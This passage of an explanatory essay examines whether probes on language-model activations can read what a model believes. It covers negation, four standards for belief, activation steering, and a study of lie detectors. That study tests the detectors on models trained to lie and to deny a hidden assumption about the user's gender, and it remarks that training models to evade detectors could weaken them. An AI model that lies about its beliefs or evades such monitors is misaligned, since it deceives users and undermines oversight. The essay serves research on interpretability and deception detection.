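Researchers have since tried to make distracting features less prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters so that the researcher can remove unwanted differences between prompts before training the probe. But the problem persists in newer methods for questions without reliable labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several on political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were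 factually correct, the answers from all but one method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to be impossible, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. Its label-free method did no better than guessing, as expected, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. A search without labels can find a distinction that is already prominent for the model, but the researcher can't choose which one.

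### Statements with "not" in later models

Labels let the researcher choose which distinction to train a probe on, but they don't guarantee that the probe learns it. In Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test, the accuracy of probes trained with labels fell from over 80% to roughly 40–60% on sentences containing "not". Later research suggests that this drop was at least partly due to the model.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that simple probes are good enough if the model represents truth consistently. As a check, they also trained probes on a copy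 of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes did little better than chance on statements that the normal model's probes classified perfectly, so the probes weren't creating the pattern.

But their standard of success was low. They measured the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher output than a randomly chosen false one, and counted anything above 50% as a success. A probe can meet that standard and still be too unreliable for reading beliefs.

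The layer a probe reads also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth layer to the tenth, they got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, and they handled both kinds only from the middle layers. It apparently takes the model several layers to process what "not" does to a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read late layers, so this doesn't explain their result. The age of their model is a more likely reason.

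Poulis and colleagues also found problems that choosing a better layer doesn't fix. Their probes were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall facts, and did much worse when it had to count or calculate first, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed which direction in the activations the probe learned.

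A probe trained on examples in which the model answers truthfully could be tracking either the truth or what the model is about to say, because the two coincide. To find out which, the researcher needs examples in which the model says something false; more negated sentences wouldn't help. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier research on models that developers had trained to answer falsely in some contexts. In those contexts, probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the false output.

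### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that no single test is enough, and proposed four standards for counting a feature as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A feature can meet each standard by degrees, and the better it does overall, the more useful they think it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires the feature to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. If beliefs explain why a model performs well, they should do so because many of them are true. This standard serves the same purpose as Davidson's principle of correspondence, which ruled out interpreting Tala as taking rain for sunshine. The accuracy standard also rules out a feature that tracks what would be true in a world very unlike ours.

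Lewis's version of charity would instead require the supposed beliefs to be reasonable given the model's evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered this standard and rejected it as too hard to test, because it is difficult to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the better text on the internet. But a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe many false things, and a test of accuracy would then count against the feature that represents those beliefs. They allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially prepared text.

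Coherence, as they define it, requires more than a low CCS loss. A probe that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" must also work when "and" joins the two. It should give the same output for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences that it does and that it doesn't should sum to 1.

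Uniformity requires the same way of reading the feature to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and people's suitability for a job. Neither charity nor rationalization requires this. If Karl's brain stored his beliefs about mushrooms in one format and his beliefs about his sister in another, his neighbours would still be right about what he believed on both subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity as useful to researchers, who have to test a probe on questions with known answers before they can trust it on others. A model whose features fail this standard might therefore have beliefs that are just hard to read.

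The use criterion requires the model to rely on the feature when it works out what to write, as a believer relies on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown why accuracy can't replace use. Suppose a man is always wrong about share prices, and his niece makes excellent forecasts by reversing his. Her forecasts depend entirely on his, but he doesn't believe them and keeps buying shares according to his own. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers from a model that never uses them.

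The use standard restores what Lewis's rationalization principle requires of beliefs, but none of the four standards mentions desires. Reading both beliefs and desires from activations would require a probe for goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to train one without independent information about what the goals are. Even so, the use standard matters most for distinguishing the model's beliefs from their hardest rivals, such as a feature that tracks what zoologists would say, because these rivals may meet the other three standards just as well.

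### Changing a feature and watching the output

Researchers can test whether an internal feature is used much more easily in models than in people, because they can repeat a model's trial exactly with only that feature changed. They can do this only very crudely with Nadia's brain.

In the simplified model with two activations, the values for "Bats can see" were 1.2 and −0.4, and a probe with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.2 gave an output of about 0.95. To reverse this reading, the researcher subtracts 1.2 times each weight from the corresponding activation, giving 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2 and −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8. The probe's total is now −2.4 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −3, and its output is about 0.05. The researcher then puts the new values into the model and runs the rest of its computation.

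Suppose the model was planning a bat enclosure and would have included soft lighting so the bats could find their food. If it leaves the lighting out after the researcher moves its activations, and explains that bats navigate by sound alone, it was probably using the feature much as one would use a belief that bats can see. If the plan doesn't change, the probe may have read something that the model doesn't use for this purpose. The researcher should also move the activations the same distance in random directions, because a large enough disturbance can spoil any plan, and only a change that depends on the direction is evidence about the feature.

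Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment of this kind in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false. Marks and Tegmark then altered the activations that seemed to mark the statement as true and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. If the model systematically gets worse at the task, it was using the feature to answer. But the test involves only one task, and altering a feature for popular opinion might also make the model worse at it if the model answers by predicting what most people would say.

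A better test is to ask the model for practical advice rather than whether a sentence is true. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone is leaving the house in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher alters the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they mark the sentence as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using the feature to give advice.

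They admit that such tests are harder for belief than for grammar. After the word "People", a model should predict "are", and if a researcher changes the plural feature to singular, it should predict "is". No belief has such a fixed effect on the next word, because its effects depend on the model's other beliefs and goals. The researcher therefore has to predict what a believer with those other beliefs and goals would do, which is radical interpretation on a small scale.

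In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers located the activations that led the model GPT-J to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted the weights there so that it answered "Rome". The model then also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone with that belief would. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who thought the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions, so the researchers had changed something that the model used, but less than the whole belief.

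### Testing lie detectors

Telling whether a speaker is lying requires knowing what the speaker believes, so lie detectors are a demanding test of whether probes can read belief. Cooney and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors. The Apollo probe reads a model's activations while the model answers. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them at the model's "yes" or "no" reply to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector uses the model's probability of saying "yes" to each of 50 unrelated questions. The researchers trained these three on examples labelled as honest or dishonest, so none of them relies on coherence. The fourth is another language model that reads the tested model's step-by-step reasoning.

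They first told 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie when answering trivia questions. They used only questions that a model answered correctly when not told to lie, and took this as evidence that it believed the correct answer. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

They then trained 13 test models with hidden behaviours. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, such a model uses the feminine "contente". The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of the proportion of lies it catches and the proportion of honest answers it passes. Guessing would score 0.5.

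| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detector that reads the model's reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an unfair advantage. The researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden beliefs, to make sure that the models held them.

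The two probes retained more information than their balanced accuracy suggests. On the trained models, each still had about a 75% chance of scoring a random lie above a random honest answer. For Apollo in particular, much of the fall in balanced accuracy came from a fixed threshold that no longer suited those models. A better threshold would raise balanced accuracy, but a 75% chance is still too low to support confident claims about what a model believes.

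The study doesn't show how well probes would detect every kind of lie. All 13 test models came from two closely related Qwen models and learned to lie by imitating examples produced with instructions to lie. A model that learned to lie differently might be easier or harder to catch. The researchers also didn't train any model to evade the detectors, and such training could make detection less accurate.

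The more basic difficulty is that the researchers needed to know what each model believed before they could score a detector, so they had to interpret the model first. They read its reasoning and checked whether the hidden belief affected its answers to new kinds of question. In the models trained to assume the user's gender, it did in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. As they point out, showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a way of detecting lies. They could therefore test the probes only on lies that some other method had exposed, and the probes' scores are only as reliable as that method. Nadia's decoder would also depend on ordinary interpretation, but her researcher could draw on far more experience of what people believe.

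### Believing and accepting

Even a feature that a model uses may not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that it could be an acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A caterer who expects 40 guests may accept that 60 are coming when she orders the food, because running out would be a disaster. Her acceptance guides what she does, and it is coherent, since she orders 60 desserts to go with the 60 main courses. People usually accept what they believe, so a test on plain facts such as the location of Paris wouldn't distinguish the two.

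Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the circumstances. A belief should change only with the evidence, whereas an acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If leftovers were expensive and running out didn't matter, the caterer would plan for 40 without changing her opinion about the number of guests. Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse to distinguish the two, because they only detect correlations between activations and a label. They add that a probe is unlikely to reveal fragmented beliefs either. They want researchers to study how models behave in many situations, and to use internal methods as part of that work.

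A defender of probes can grant that training a probe doesn't separate belief from acceptance, and then use the trained probe in an experiment that might. Suppose a coding agent has read in a log that someone backed up some images, and a probe outputs a credence of 0.95 for "There is a backup". At that credence, an agent that wants to finish quickly should skip a one-step check if a missing backup would take only 10 steps to fix. If it would take 1,000 steps, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 steps, so the agent should check.

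The experimenter raises the stakes and leaves the log unchanged. If the agent starts checking and the probe still outputs 0.95, the feature is behaving like a belief, since only the action changed with the stakes. If the output drops to 0.3, the feature looks more like an acceptance. The experimenter then restores the original stakes and deletes the log entry. If the feature is a belief based on that entry, the output should now fall.

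Someone who saw only that the agent had started to check couldn't tell whether it had become less confident or whether the same confidence was no longer enough. The probe's reading can add to the behavioural evidence by helping to decide between these explanations, but only because the experimenter also knows what the agent has read, what it is trying to do and what it did.

The defender can also appeal to parity here. A decoder trained on the caterer's brain scans might not distinguish what she believes about the guests from what she accepts for the purpose of ordering. Her friends can tell the difference because they know why she orders extra food and what she says when nothing depends on the answer.

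In the experiment with the agent, a user who suddenly stresses how bad it would be if the backup were missing may have a reason to doubt that it exists, so the agent could sensibly become less confident too. The experimenter would have to raise the stakes in several ways, including some that gave no hint about whether the backup existed, before concluding from a lower reading that the feature was only an acceptance.
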